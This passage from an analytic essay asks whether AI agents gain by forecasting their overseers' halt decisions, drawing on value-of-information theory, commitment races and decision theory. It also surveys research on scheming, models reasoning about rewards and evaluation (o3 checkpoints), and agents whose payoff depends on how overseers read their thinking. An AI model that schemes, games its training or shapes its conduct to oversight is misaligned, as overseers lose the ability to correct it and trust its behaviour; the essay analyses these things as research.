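An agent may have good reason to forecast its overseers' decisions but be unable to do so by thinking. In *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, a paper on programs that plan by simulating possible futures, Sezener and Dayan (2020) distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty is epistemic if the agent lacks facts about the world, and computational if it has the facts but hasn't done the necessary calculations. Deliberation can remove only computational uncertainty, so premise 4 depends on how much of the agent's uncertainty about its overseers is computational.

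### What the agent's evidence already contains

Suppose the research agent has its overseers' written rules for halting projects, its own accounts, and notes on thirty earlier reviews. If the rules require a halt whenever a project overspends for two months in a row, the agent can work out from its accounts whether its project is heading for a halt. It might also learn from the notes that the overseers make exceptions for nearly finished projects.

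But however long the agent thinks about these documents, it can't discover that a director privately intends to close the department, or that a fire will destroy the laboratory in May. It can estimate how often such things happen. If accidents ended three of the thirty earlier projects, it might put the risk at about 10%, but it can't work out whether an accident will end its own project.

In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) tested a language model on a related task, predicting the survey answers of particular people. They asked the model to play the chief financial officer of a named company on a given date and rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100, then compared its forecasts with 6,075 real answers. Giving the model more of a person's earlier answers made its forecasts more accurate, and helped more than any other information. The forecasts varied about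 90% as much as the real answers for people with earlier answers, but only 26% as much for first-time respondents, so the model gave similar scores to people it had no record of.

The model could also search the web, so this did not test deliberation alone. For the survey of early 2020, the researchers told the model to use nothing published after 14 February. Its forecasts showed no fall in optimism, and the real executives did not see the pandemic coming either. An agent could understand its overseers very well and still fail to foresee an event that changes their minds.

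Other studies are less encouraging about predicting individuals. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) examined digital twins, language models set up to answer as particular people. Full personal profiles made the twins only slightly more accurate about individuals, and the twins did about as well as a conventional statistical program trained on roughly 75 people's answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that predictions often stayed close to the population average, which can keep the average error low without distinguishing between people. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), the twins behaved more like *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational figure of economic theory, than like human decision-makers. An agent with the same bias might never expect its overseers to halt a profitable project because they were nervous, and thinking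 longer might not correct the mistake.

In *WorldReasoner*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) compared extra reasoning with extra evidence. They gave six models questions about real events, each with a simulated date, and hid everything published after that date. Using only what they had learned in training, the models answered 58.7% of the questions correctly. When they also had to build a graph of causes and effects from that knowledge, they got 56.6%. When they could instead search news articles published before the simulated date, they got 68.8%.

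The average effect of extra reasoning combines improvements of about 2 to 5 percentage points in three models with declines of about 7 points in two others. The experiment tested only one kind of reasoning, on public events that may depend mostly on facts the models didn't have. Reasoning might help more with questions about written rules. Extra evidence doesn't always help either. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that recent news made some forecasts worse, partly because models relied too heavily on rumours and the latest events.

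Premise 4 is therefore plausible for an agent that has a long record of its overseers' decisions but hasn't studied it yet, and much less plausible for an agent that has just met them.

### Asking instead

The research agent could also ask its overseers whether they plan to halt the project. If the risk of a halt is 20%, a forecast that is right 80% of the time has a gross value of 4.4 points, while a reliable answer is worth 8. If thinking lowers the payoff by 1 point, the agent should ask rather than think as long as asking lowers it by less than 4.6. Once it has the answer, it gains nothing by thinking about the question.

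Asking can take a long time. Graham and colleagues tested their method partly because surveys of executives take time and reach only some companies. An agent that must choose tonight can't wait for a board that meets every three months. The overseers may also be undecided, and then their honest answer might be no more precise than the agent's own estimate.

The prospect of an answer can even give an agent a reason to think. According to *Free Information Acquisition* (2023), people who expect free information later may benefit from a small amount of early information that would otherwise be worthless. Suppose the research agent has an old file that would let it forecast a halt with 55% accuracy. Only a forecast more than 55.6% accurate would change its decision, so reading the file is pointless. Now suppose an overseer will soon give a hint that is also right 55% of the time, and that the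 hint and the file err independently. If both indicate no halt, the risk of one falls to about 14%, and the agent should continue without writing reports. The file and the hint are worth about 0.4 together, although each is worthless alone. If the overseer were going to give a complete answer instead, the agent would have no use for the file.

### When the first hour is worth nothing

Radner and Stiglitz proved in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value, even if more of it would be useful. Let θ be the amount of information, starting from zero, and let V(θ) be the expected utility of the best decision the agent can make with it, before subtracting any cost. The result is that

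V′(0) = 0

Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, set out the original conditions:

- The world has finitely many possible states, and the agent can receive finitely many signals.
- The probability of each signal in each state changes smoothly as θ rises from zero.
- The agent has a best way of responding to signals that changes continuously as θ approaches zero. With no information, it takes the same action whatever the signal.

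If a larger amount of information is valuable, its value must at some point rise faster than its quantity. If each unit takes the same resources to acquire, an agent should therefore acquire either none or a substantial amount.

Each action is best over a range of beliefs, and a little information usually leaves the agent's belief inside the same range. Whitmeyer (2024) explains this usual intuition in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, and it also explains why the 60% weather forecast in the concert example is worthless.

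Weak clues also help little when an agent can adjust its choices gradually. Suppose an agent must estimate its future budget and its loss is the square of its error. In the standard model, a clue whose correlation with the true budget is 0.1 changes the estimate but removes only 1% of the expected loss. A clue with a correlation of 0.2 removes 4%.

Chade and Schlee extend the theorem to cases with infinitely many states and signals, but they call their conditions strong and give examples where the result fails. One exception is when the agent is already indifferent between its options. If the risk of a halt is exactly 1/6, even a forecast with 51% accuracy is worth about 0.17 to the research agent. Another exception is information that usually reveals nothing but occasionally shows for certain whether a halt will happen. Suppose each page of a contract has a 1% chance of containing a clause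 that does this, and otherwise reveals nothing. The first page is then worth 1% of 8, or 0.08, so the agent can expect to benefit from reading just that page.

The result also depends on how one measures information. If θ is the number of observations, for example, even the first few have a positive value in some standard models. But Chade and Schlee construct a case where the value of further observations keeps increasing, and they doubt that any general model can rule this out. Changing the units doesn't help an agent that faces a steady price, because it changes the cost curve as well as the value curve.

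Whitmeyer measures information by how far it moves the agent's beliefs on average. Even a small amount is valuable if the agent can choose the most useful information of that quantity, but almost always worthless if it receives the least useful. This suggests that how an agent thinks about its overseers matters as much as how long. Looking for a decisive clause could be useful within minutes, while the agent might have to mull over a general impression of the overseers' mood for a long time before doing so changed anything.

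*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a condition for zero marginal value that depends only on how the signals relate to the facts. If evidence about overseers meets that condition, the first small amount of it has zero marginal value to any agent, whatever its goal.

### Stopping too soon

Suppose the research agent has ten old files like the one above. Each gives an independent forecast that is right 55% of the time, and reading a file reduces the agent's payoff by 0.05.

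| Files read | Gross value | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.42 | 0.92 |

An agent that looks only one computation ahead will read none of the files, because reading the first has a negative net value, even though an agent that considers the whole pile should read at least some. Hay and colleagues prove that an agent following this one-step rule may stop thinking too early, but never continues when the best possible policy would stop.

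According to Callaway and colleagues, the one-step rule is optimal if each computation helps less than the one before, and otherwise leads to too little thinking. In their tornado example, it may take two simulations rather than one to rule out an evacuation safely. In their task of collecting evidence before a bet, their program did 20.3% better on average than the one-step rule because it also factored in the value of perfect information.

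This error affects every subject, but some more than others. An agent that uses the one-step rule will favour questions that a single calculation can settle and neglect those where the evidence consists of many weak clues, as it often does for questions about overseers' intentions. If such an agent never thinks about its overseers, it may just be stopping too soon, so its behaviour doesn't prove that thinking about them would have negative net value.

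### Why the exact value is out of reach

An agent could avoid such mistakes by calculating the full value of thinking, including all the thoughts that might follow. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, by Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, analyses what this calculation requires. At each step, their agent either follows its current plan or pauses to improve it, and the world may change during the pause. The best choice depends on the state of both the world and the planning program, so the agent has to solve a new decision problem in which each state combines a state of the world with a state of the program.

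Lin and colleagues prove that this problem is at most polynomially harder than running the original planning program to the end, which is a mild increase by the standards of complexity theory. They also explain why exact metareasoning is still impractical. It takes time that the agent could have spent planning, so the agent must decide how long to spend on metareasoning, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. The construction in their proof also runs the planning program until it finishes, by which time the agent has already solved the planning problem. Finally, the proof assumes that the agent knows in advance how each step of planning will change its plan. Without that knowledge, the agent has to learn how its own planner behaves.

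Their practical method uses a planner that keeps upper and lower limits on the cost of reaching the goal. The agent estimates how much more planning would reduce the upper limit and compares that reduction with the cost of pausing. It makes the one-step assumption that it will never think again after the current step. But it repeats the estimate at every step, so it can resume thinking if it stopped too early.

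Sezener and Dayan try to look further ahead by calculating two values for an option, one assuming the agent will do no more thinking and the other assuming it will eventually resolve all its remaining uncertainty. The true value lies between them. In their illustration, someone chooses between a room with two boxes and a room with five, then opens one box and keeps the money. Each box is equally likely to hold 0 or 100. If the person must pick a box without looking, both rooms are worth 50. If the person can look inside all the boxes in the chosen room before picking, the first room is worth 75 and the second about 97. For the same reason, a research plan that lets the agent act on later conclusions about overseers can be worth more than one that doesn't, even before the agent has reached any.

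These methods work on problems where the program has an explicit model of what each action does. An agent has no comparable model of a board of directors, so it can judge premise 5 only roughly. Its estimate of the thinking's value may be no better than its forecast of what the board will do.

### Power, delay and checking again

Lin and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover planning its route as a sandstorm approaches. Computation uses power, and if the rover thinks for too long without taking shelter, the storm may damage it. The rover may be short of time even with a full battery, or short of power even in calm weather. Extra hardware can save time by using more power. If the research agent can divide an hour's calculation among ten machines, it may finish in six minutes, but it will use at least as much energy.

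An agent could also use computation to reconsider the risk of a halt before every decision, but without new evidence it may only reach the same conclusion again. Graham and colleagues put each of their questions to the model three times, and about 96% of the variation in its forecasts came from differences between survey responses, not between repeated attempts. Asking a fourth time would probably have added little, though the model's consistency doesn't mean its forecasts were right.

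The agent can avoid much of this loss by storing its conclusions. When the agent in Lin and colleagues' model pauses its planning to act, it can later resume from the same point. Suppose working out how the overseers decide lowers the research agent's payoff by 3 points, and the result raises its payoff from each of ten later decisions by 1. If the agent starts from scratch every time, it loses 2 points on each decision, or 20 in total. If it writes down the result and looking it up lowers the payoff by 0.1 each time, it gains 10 − 3 − 1 = 6 points in total.

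Storage therefore supports premise 5, because a single piece of thinking can improve enough decisions to justify the computation it takes. But it also means the agent does a tenth as much thinking. An agent that handles the subject well might study its overseers carefully at the start of a project and then hardly think about them for months.

A stored conclusion can become outdated. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that the overseers change their policy, and an agent would lose 5 points on a decision if it relied on the old policy after a change. If checking uses 0.3 points, it becomes worthwhile about three months after the last check. News that the company has appointed a new director would justify checking earlier, because it makes a policy change more likely.

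### What else the agent could think about

Thinking about overseers can pass all these tests and still be the wrong thing to do, because premise 8 compares it with every rival question. Suppose the research agent must choose between two methods for a project worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The established method succeeds with probability 0.70. The new one is equally likely to have a success rate of 0.95 or 0.40, for an average of 0.675. Without further information, the agent should use the established method, which has an expected value of 70. If it knew the new method's success rate, it could expect 95 half the time and 70 otherwise, for an average of 82.5. Learning the new method's success rate is therefore worth 12.5, compared with 8 for the perfect halt forecast.

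| | Perfect answer | 80% accurate | 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the overseers halt the project? | 8.0 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Which success rate does the new method have? | 12.5 | 7.0 | 1.5 |

The question about methods is worth more than the question about overseers at each level of accuracy. If both projects were worth 1,000 times as much, every figure in the table would be 1,000 times larger and the ranking would stay the same. Larger stakes can make thinking about overseers worth the computation it uses, but they can't give it priority if they raise the value of both questions by the same factor.

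The ranking can change if thinking answers one question more accurately than the other. Suppose an hour with the overseers' records predicts a halt with 80% accuracy, while an hour of theory about the new method is only 60% accurate because nobody has tried the method. The agent should then spend the hour on its overseers, for a gain of 4.4 instead of 1.5. It should also study them first if the established method succeeds 90% of the time, since even a perfect answer about the new method would then be worth only 2.5.

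These comparisons depend on the project, but the argument has to hold for almost any long-horizon goal. Its defenders might point out that a shutdown would interrupt nearly every project, while the new method matters only to this one. But a failed server can stop almost any project as completely as an overseer can, and the sandstorm threatens the rover whatever it was sent to do.

Such risks can also reduce the value of predicting overseers. Suppose the research agent's server might fail before the project ends, and the interim reports would save the same results after a failure as after a halt. If the server has a 10% chance of failing, independent of any halt, a perfect forecast of the halt is worth 3.2 instead of 8. If the chance is 20%, the forecast is worth nothing, because the agent should write the reports even when it is certain that its overseers won't intervene.

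Competitors are another general risk. Another laboratory might publish the same results first or buy up the computing time the agent needs. The timber program has to consider whether other growers are planting oak, since a glut would lower the price when its own trees mature. Competitors have good reason to hide their plans, so the agent may have little evidence about them and can't expect an honest answer if it asks. Overseers may leave a better record to study, but they are also often easier to ask, so studying the record is less useful.

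The same overseers may decide whether to stop an agent, how much computing power it gets and which results to accept, so studying them carefully can help the agent with more decisions than studying the server's failure rate would. This gives many agents a reason to think about their overseers at some point, but it doesn't show that they should do so before working on their main technical problem.

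An agent should not always give every promising question a share of its time. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* considers how to divide a limited number of measurements among many identical alternatives. Measuring each one a few times may achieve very little, so it is often better to ignore some alternatives and concentrate on the rest. Similarly, an agent with five equally promising questions might do best to think hard about two of them, and those two need not include a question about its overseers.

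## When overseers can see or anticipate the thinking

Every calculation of the shutdown forecast so far has assumed that the risk of a halt is the same whether or not the agent thinks about it. Premise 6 supports this assumption by ruling out reactions that leave the agent worse off. If the premise fails, thinking can lower the agent's expected utility even when it uses no resources and produces a useful forecast. This seems to contradict a well-known theorem about free information.

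### Good's theorem

I. J. Good published the standard proof in a three-page note in 1967. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, quotes Good's conclusion that "in expectation, it pays to take into account further evidence", provided the cost of collecting and using it is negligible. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions in the work of Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and Hosiasson, a Warsaw logician who published hers in 1931.

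Suppose an agent can either choose an action now or first make a free observation, which will have one of several results, E. The theorem is that

Σ P(E) · max EU(a | E) ≥ max Σ P(E) · EU(a | E)

where the sums run over the possible results. On the left, the agent learns the result and then picks the best action for it. On the right, it picks a single action for all the results. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise the nation's total income after tax. It can impose one tax regime on the whole country or choose the best regime for each state. Choosing state by state can't reduce the total, because the best regime for a state yields at least as much there as any national regime would. The two sides of the formula are equal only if some action is best whatever the result.

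Good also applied the theorem to evidence the agent already has. He treated consulting one's own records as an observation, so an agent should keep consulting them as long as this uses almost no time or resources. The research agent's old files are records of this kind. The theorem therefore seems to show that thinking about overseers, under the same condition, may be useless but can't be harmful.

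The proof makes several assumptions:

- The observation is free, in money, time and lost opportunities.
- The agent maximises expected utility, and is certain that it will still do so afterwards.
- Its preferences over outcomes stay the same.
- It updates by conditionalisation, which means that its new probability for a claim is its old probability for that claim given the result.
- The possible results exclude one another, and the agent learns exactly which one is true.
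- Making the observation does not affect any event on which the success of its actions depends.

Some of these can fail even when nobody else is involved. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with 60 possible hand positions and no markings. Someone who glances at it can narrow the position down only to the true one and its two neighbours. One bet pays $1 if the position is odd, another pays $1 if it is even, and each costs 60 cents. Without looking, the person should take neither bet. If the hand is at an odd position, a glance leaves one odd and two even positions open, so the person bets on even and loses 60 cents. The reverse happens at an even position, so someone who looks is certain to lose 60 cents.

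The person can't avoid the problem by betting the other way, because they can't tell exactly which three positions the glance has left open. The possible results overlap, so the fifth assumption fails. Ahmed and Salow accept that this account of perception is debatable, but think a supposed platitude shouldn't depend on rejecting it. An agent with only a vague impression of its overseers might have a similar problem.

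The sixth assumption is that an observation changes what the agent believes about a halt but not how likely a halt is. This fails if the overseers see the agent thinking about halts and become more willing to order one, because the thinking has then changed both.

### Knowledge that harms its holder

Wheeler illustrates the problem with George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of the used-car market. Suppose half of a dealer's cars are good and half are bad.

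| | Worth to the buyer | Worth to the dealer |
|---|---|---|
| Good car | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| Bad car | $4,000 | $2,000 |

If neither side can tell the cars apart, a car is worth $7,000 on average to the buyer and $5,000 to the dealer. They can trade at $6,000, and the dealer gains $1,000 on average. If the dealer then learns which cars are good, and the buyer knows this, the buyer won't pay $6,000, because the dealer would sell only the bad cars at that price. Only bad cars are sold, at perhaps $3,000. The dealer still gains $1,000 on each of those but nothing on the good cars, so learning about the cars has halved the dealer's average gain to $500, even though the information was free.

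The dealer can't recover the loss by ignoring the information, as an agent acting alone could, because the buyer has no reason to believe the dealer will ignore it. Wheeler points out that one way to restore the market is to make dealers as ignorant as their customers. Another is to certify the cars and back the certificates with a warranty, so that customers know what dealers know.

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that such examples compare the outcomes of two different games. In the second game, the buyer has also learned that the dealer can tell the cars apart. Neyman makes the comparison within a single larger game and proves that if only one player's information improves, that player can't be worse off in equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. His result helps to locate the danger in premise 6. The agent is harmed by what its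 overseers learn, or think they have learned, about it, rather than by what it learns about them.

### Commitment races

Learning about another party can also weaken an agent's bargaining position. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) observe in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that when moving first is an advantage, seeing the first player's move hurts the second player. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws out the steering wheel wins if the other driver sees it and can still swerve.

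Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that thinking alone can put an agent in the second driver's position. Suppose A and B must divide 10 points, and both get nothing if their demands total more than 10. If A has committed to demanding 8 and B works this out, B should demand 2. But if A knows that B never considers others' commitments and always demands 5, A should demand 5 too. B therefore gets 3 more points if A knows that B doesn't consider A's commitments.

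In this setting, which agent moves first depends on how much each has learned about the other when it chooses, not on clock time. Both have a reason to commit early, before they have thought much about the other, and the result can be disastrous. If A and B both commit to demanding 8, neither gets anything.

Kokotajlo says he holds his claims weakly, and he limits them to agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and disregard how a situation came about. He also accepts that reputation usually prevents such behaviour when the stakes are low, since giving in to one bully attracts others. One reply is that B can think about A without always giving in. If B accepts a demand for 8 points slightly less than five times in eight, A gets slightly less than 5 points on average by making it, and would do better to ask for an even split. But B must sometimes be willing to refuse 2 points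 and take nothing, which an agent that considered only the consequences from that moment on would not do.

The problem remains open. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that a superintelligent AI could resist this kind of pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still hoped the method would stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

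B's ignorance helps in this game only because A chooses its demand with B's likely response in mind, and most oversight doesn't work that way. If overseers halt every project that overspends for two months in a row, an agent that fails to work out the rule gains nothing and will be halted without having prepared. Modelling overseers weakens an agent's position only if the overseers' policy depends on whether they expect the agent to model them and the two sides want different things.

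### The interim reports again

The research agent's choice about interim reports shows how much a reaction can matter. The risk of a halt is again 20%, the forecast is right 80% of the time, and the thinking now has no computing cost. Without thinking, the agent should write reports, for an expected 82. If the overseers see the deliberation and the risk of a halt becomes p, following the forecast is worth

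98(1 − p) + 40p = 98 − 58p

With the same payoffs as before, the agent averages 98 when the run finishes and 40 when the overseers halt it.

| How the overseers respond | Risk of a halt | Expected value with thinking | Gain or loss from thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| They become suspicious | 30% | 80.6 | −1.4 |
| They don't respond | 20% | 86.4 | +4.4 |
| They are reassured | 10% | 92.2 | +10.2 |

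The agent does the same thinking and gets an equally accurate forecast in all three rows. Being observed can therefore raise or lower the value of that thinking, depending on how the overseer responds.

The forecast is still useful when the overseers become suspicious. At a 30% risk, the agent could expect only 78 without it, which is 4 points less than before the suspicion. The forecast recovers 2.6 of those points, and one that was right more than about 86% of the time would recover them all. With the 80% forecast, the thinking is worthwhile as long as the risk rises no higher than about 27.6%.

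When the overseers are reassured, most of the gain comes from their change of mind rather than from the forecast. At a 10% risk, the agent could press on without a forecast and expect 90, so the change of mind accounts for 8 of the 10.2 points. The agent would get those 8 points even if its thinking produced nothing useful. The value of computation normally measures how much thinking improves the agent's decision, and these points don't come from such an improvement.

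The overseers' reaction also affects premise 8. For the same agent, an 80% accurate answer about its new research method was worth 7 points. That is more than the shutdown forecast is worth if the overseers become suspicious or don't respond, but less than the forecast is worth if they are reassured.

Often the agent won't know how the overseers will react. If the risk is 30% when they become suspicious and 10% when they don't, the agent should think about them unless it is more than about 88% sure that they will become suspicious. But to estimate that probability, it has to consider how they react to being studied, which already involves thinking about them. If they can see that thinking too, the agent can't determine whether premise 6 holds before taking the risk that the premise concerns.

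### What the overseers infer

Whether the overseers should become suspicious depends on which agents tend to think about halts. Suppose they believe that 10% of agents like this one would resist a shutdown. If 80% of resisting agents think about halts, and only 40% of cooperative ones do, seeing such thinking should raise the overseers' estimate from 10% to about 18%. But cooperative agents might think about halts more often than resisting ones, because they want to leave their work in good order. If 60% of cooperative agents do so and only 20% of resisting ones do, the same observation should lower the estimate to about 4%.

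If every agent thinks about halts, overseers learn nothing from seeing one do so, and their estimate should stay at 10%. So the more widely agents follow the value-of-computation argument, the less reason overseers have to react merely because an agent is thinking about them. They could still react to what it concludes or plans to do.

Overseers may also anticipate the thinking instead of observing it. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a case where a prediction alone can make free information harmful. A reliable predictor has already filled a black box and a white box. A person must choose one of them, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining.

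| | Predicted to look | Predicted not to look |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | $1 | $0 |
| White box | $0 | $2 |

The person thinks the two predictions equally likely. Without looking, they should take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If they look, they will become confident that the predictor foresaw their looking, and they will take the black box. Judged before looking, that choice is worth only 50 cents. The harm comes from what the person infers from having looked, since the weather has no bearing on the boxes.

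This reasoning uses causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would bring about. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what an agent should expect on learning that it had taken that action. The theories can disagree about whether to think about overseers. Suppose the research agent's overseers predicted, before the run began, whether it would deliberate about a halt. They set the risk at 30% if they predicted that it would, and at 20% otherwise.

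On the causal view, the agent can no longer change the risk. Thinking adds 2.6 points if the risk is 30% and 4.4 if it is 20%, so the agent should think. On the evidential view, a decision to think is evidence that the risk is 30%. If the overseers' predictions are almost always right, the agent should expect roughly 80.6 points from thinking and 82 from not thinking, so it should not think. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a reliable predictor, has the same structure. Agents that follow the causal view end up with less on average, although each would have done even worse by not thinking once its overseers had set the risk.

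## Whether trained AI systems spend thought this way

An agent can have good reason to think about its overseers and still never do it. Premise 9 is that real AI systems allocate their thinking according to its value. Researchers can test this by reading the long train of thought that reasoning language models write before they answer. These models don't normally calculate what each thought is worth. They get their habits of thought from training, so whether premise 9 is true depends on which habits training produces.

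### How training allocates thought

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be another model or a program that runs tests. Training then makes the model more likely to produce text like that in its high-scoring attempts, including the reasoning, so kinds of thought that tend to appear in successful attempts become more common.

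A trained system's habits of thought can look like good metareasoning, but they are tuned to reward during training. Suppose the plantation program learned its work in one-year simulations that scored the health of its seedlings. Thinking about pests would raise its scores, and so might working out how the simulation measures health. Thinking about a shutdown in year 20 could not raise them, because every simulation ends after one year. The program could therefore finish training with no habit of considering shutdown, even though its goal depends on the state of the forest in forty years. Simulations that lasted the full forty years and included occasional shutdowns might teach it the habit.

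Training can also reinforce useless thoughts. A widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares several attempts at the same question and gives every part of an attempt the same credit. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, so each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1. If a useless second check of the answer appears in three of the successes and two of the failures, its credits add up to +1, and training makes such checks slightly more common.

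Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, found signs of this in Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model. They located the first sentence in the model's reasoning that contained the correct answer. As training went on, words associated with checking became more common both before and after that sentence. The model also repeated its answer more often in successful attempts than in failed attempts at the same question.

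They then changed the training to favour versions of successful attempts that stopped soon after reaching the answer. Three Qwen models trained this way used 22% to 28% fewer tokens (the word fragments models write in) for thinking than the original models. Average accuracy rose slightly in two of them and fell by one percentage point in the largest. Ordinary GRPO training shortened the thinking by only 2% to 9%.

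These models lost almost no accuracy by checking their answers less, so much of the checking must have been worth very little. Some checking may still be reasonable, since a model can't be sure that its first answer is right. The training used only maths problems, and the savings were smaller on coding problems, at 8% to 17%. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can think about something often without gaining much from it, and the same could be true of thoughts about overseers.

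Developers can also reward useful thinking directly. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based a training score on the value of computation:

score = log p(correct answer | question, thinking) − log p(correct answer | question) − γ × tokens

The first two terms measure how much the thinking raises the probability that the model gives the correct answer. Doubling that probability counts the same whether it rises from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%. The last term penalizes each token, with γ setting the size of the penalty.

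The model wrote four trains of thought for each question, and the researchers trained it on those that scored above average. Two small Llama models trained this way used 23% and 32% fewer tokens than when trained with a standard method, which keeps any reasoning that leads to a correct answer, and they were at least as accurate. Meta's instruction-tuned versions wrote longer reasoning and adjusted its length poorly to the question's difficulty. Rewarding correct answers was therefore not enough to make these models think efficiently.

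Even this score measures only how much a thought helps answer the question at hand. It also requires a known answer, and nobody has one for a forty-year plantation.

### The cost of thinking beyond the task

Thinking about the distant future takes computation away from the task the grader will score. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives this as a reason to doubt that training will produce schemers, which are models that do well in training as part of a plan to get power later.

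A schemer has to reason from its distant goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training. It also has to judge, perhaps repeatedly, whether its opportunity has come. If it works against its overseers in the meantime, it must also think about how to avoid being caught. A model whose only goal is a high score can skip all of this. Researchers call the schemer's extra computation a speed cost.

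Carlsmith illustrates how much computation a model might use in deciding to play along with training, using the example of a model that can perform just under 10,000 computational steps in sequence for each input. If the decision takes at least ten steps, and the model does no useful work on the task until it has decided, the decision uses at least about 0.1% of the available computation.

He compares this with a possible advantage of scheming, which is that a schemer can have a simpler goal. He estimates that storing a concept such as honesty takes at most 0.0001% of a very large model's parameters. The speed cost is a thousand times larger as a percentage, so he thinks it probably outweighs the saving. But the two percentages measure different resources, and he calls the calculation "very initial and hazy".

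The argument might not apply to a model that can do the extra reasoning in parallel with its work, or one that can remember its decision instead of making it again for every input. Carlsmith suggests that a model could store the conclusion that it should do well in training, but that the results of checking for an opportunity would be harder to store because circumstances change. He adds that training might preserve the stored conclusion and remove the goal that first led to it. The model would then keep behaving as if it had a long-term plan, without thinking about one.

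His other main caveat is slack, or how much waste training tolerates. A 0.1% difference may be too small to matter compared with choices such as how much room a model has for its reasoning or when developers stop training it.

The research agent's goal is harmless, but it too has less computation for a graded exercise if it spends part of the exercise thinking about next year's budget. If it has little computation to spare, its score falls and training discourages the habit. If it has plenty, the habit can survive, but training does not encourage it. The lost computation therefore counts against premise 9 only when the agent has little to spare, and training with plenty to spare does little to support the premise.

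### What DeepSeek R1 and o3 wrote down

DeepSeek R1, released in 2025, was one of the first reasoning models whose full reasoning outsiders could read. In *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, Roger (2025) points out that R1 can plan over many steps, knows a lot about how developers train AI, and sometimes finds ways to get reward without doing the task properly. Yet he sees no scheming in its reasoning during ordinary training. He says the same of R1-Zero, a related model that DeepSeek trained without any pressure to make its reasoning look harmless.

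Roger doubts that speed costs explain this. He is 75% confident that if R1-Zero had begun with a habit of writing a short scheming passage before each answer, a similar amount of training would not have removed it, even with a mild penalty for length. He offers three other explanations:

- Models learn mostly from human text, and people who try hard to solve maths problems are rarely scheming. Reinforcement learning adds little to this. A few megabytes of examples can teach an ordinary language model to reason like R1, whose own weights take up far more space.
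- The same network writes both the short answers and the long reasoning, so a model that is pleasant in its answers is likely to have similar traits in its reasoning.
- Most of the training improves skill at the task. Roger guesses that R1 was already trying its hardest on maths after 10 of its 10,000 training steps. A model would also struggle to guess how the grader works, so learning to do the task well is easier.

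The last explanation matters most for premise 9, because it implies that thinking about graders has little value to a model even when its only aim is reward. Roger is 90% confident that telling a model to consider how its training examples were produced would not help it learn faster. These are forecasts about experiments he proposes, not results.

In a reply to Roger's post, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, argued that Roger was wrong about OpenAI's models. He cited a late checkpoint (a copy of a model saved partway through training) of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. This checkpoint produced long passages about what the reward might be in many different environments, far more than earlier checkpoints did.

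Roger accepted that he should have limited his claim to ordinary training environments. The examples Schoen had quoted came from scenarios that gave the model an incentive to break rules and hide it, and Roger thought a true schemer would also scheme elsewhere. Schoen answered that other tests had given the model no goal or role. He also said that OpenAI and Apollo had published no general claim about what the model wrote in OpenAI's own capability training, and that this wasn't evidence that nothing had happened there.

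They also disagreed about what R1's behaviour means. Schoen thought R1 had no hidden long-term goal because developers had not yet trained such models on long tasks. Roger agreed that the o3 checkpoint was doing something related to gaming its training, but thought it lacked the systematic awareness of its situation that would make scheming likely.

Schoen's evidence counts strongly against Roger's claim that models gain little by guessing at rewards. It counts less against his claim about scheming, since a model can think constantly about its next grade without having any plans beyond it.

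### How often models reason about oversight

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied the o3 checkpoints more closely in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They use "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario it was given. This includes cases where the model doesn't decide whether it is in a test, or is wrong about how it will be judged.

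The checkpoints came from reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's abilities, before any safety training. The researchers gave them alignment tests, which checked for behaviour such as lying about unfinished work or deliberately doing badly, and capability tests, which were hard engineering tasks that OpenAI uses internally. Another model marked each sample whose written reasoning contained metagaming.

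On the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model said it might be in an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6% during this training, although it included no alignment environments. On the capability tests, the share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both sets of tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report similar increases in more recent training runs.

Researchers asked the model to tell real tasks from tests and found that it had not become significantly better at this. It had apparently become more inclined to think about evaluation without becoming more able to recognise it. That makes the result relevant to premise 9, which is about how a system uses its thinking.

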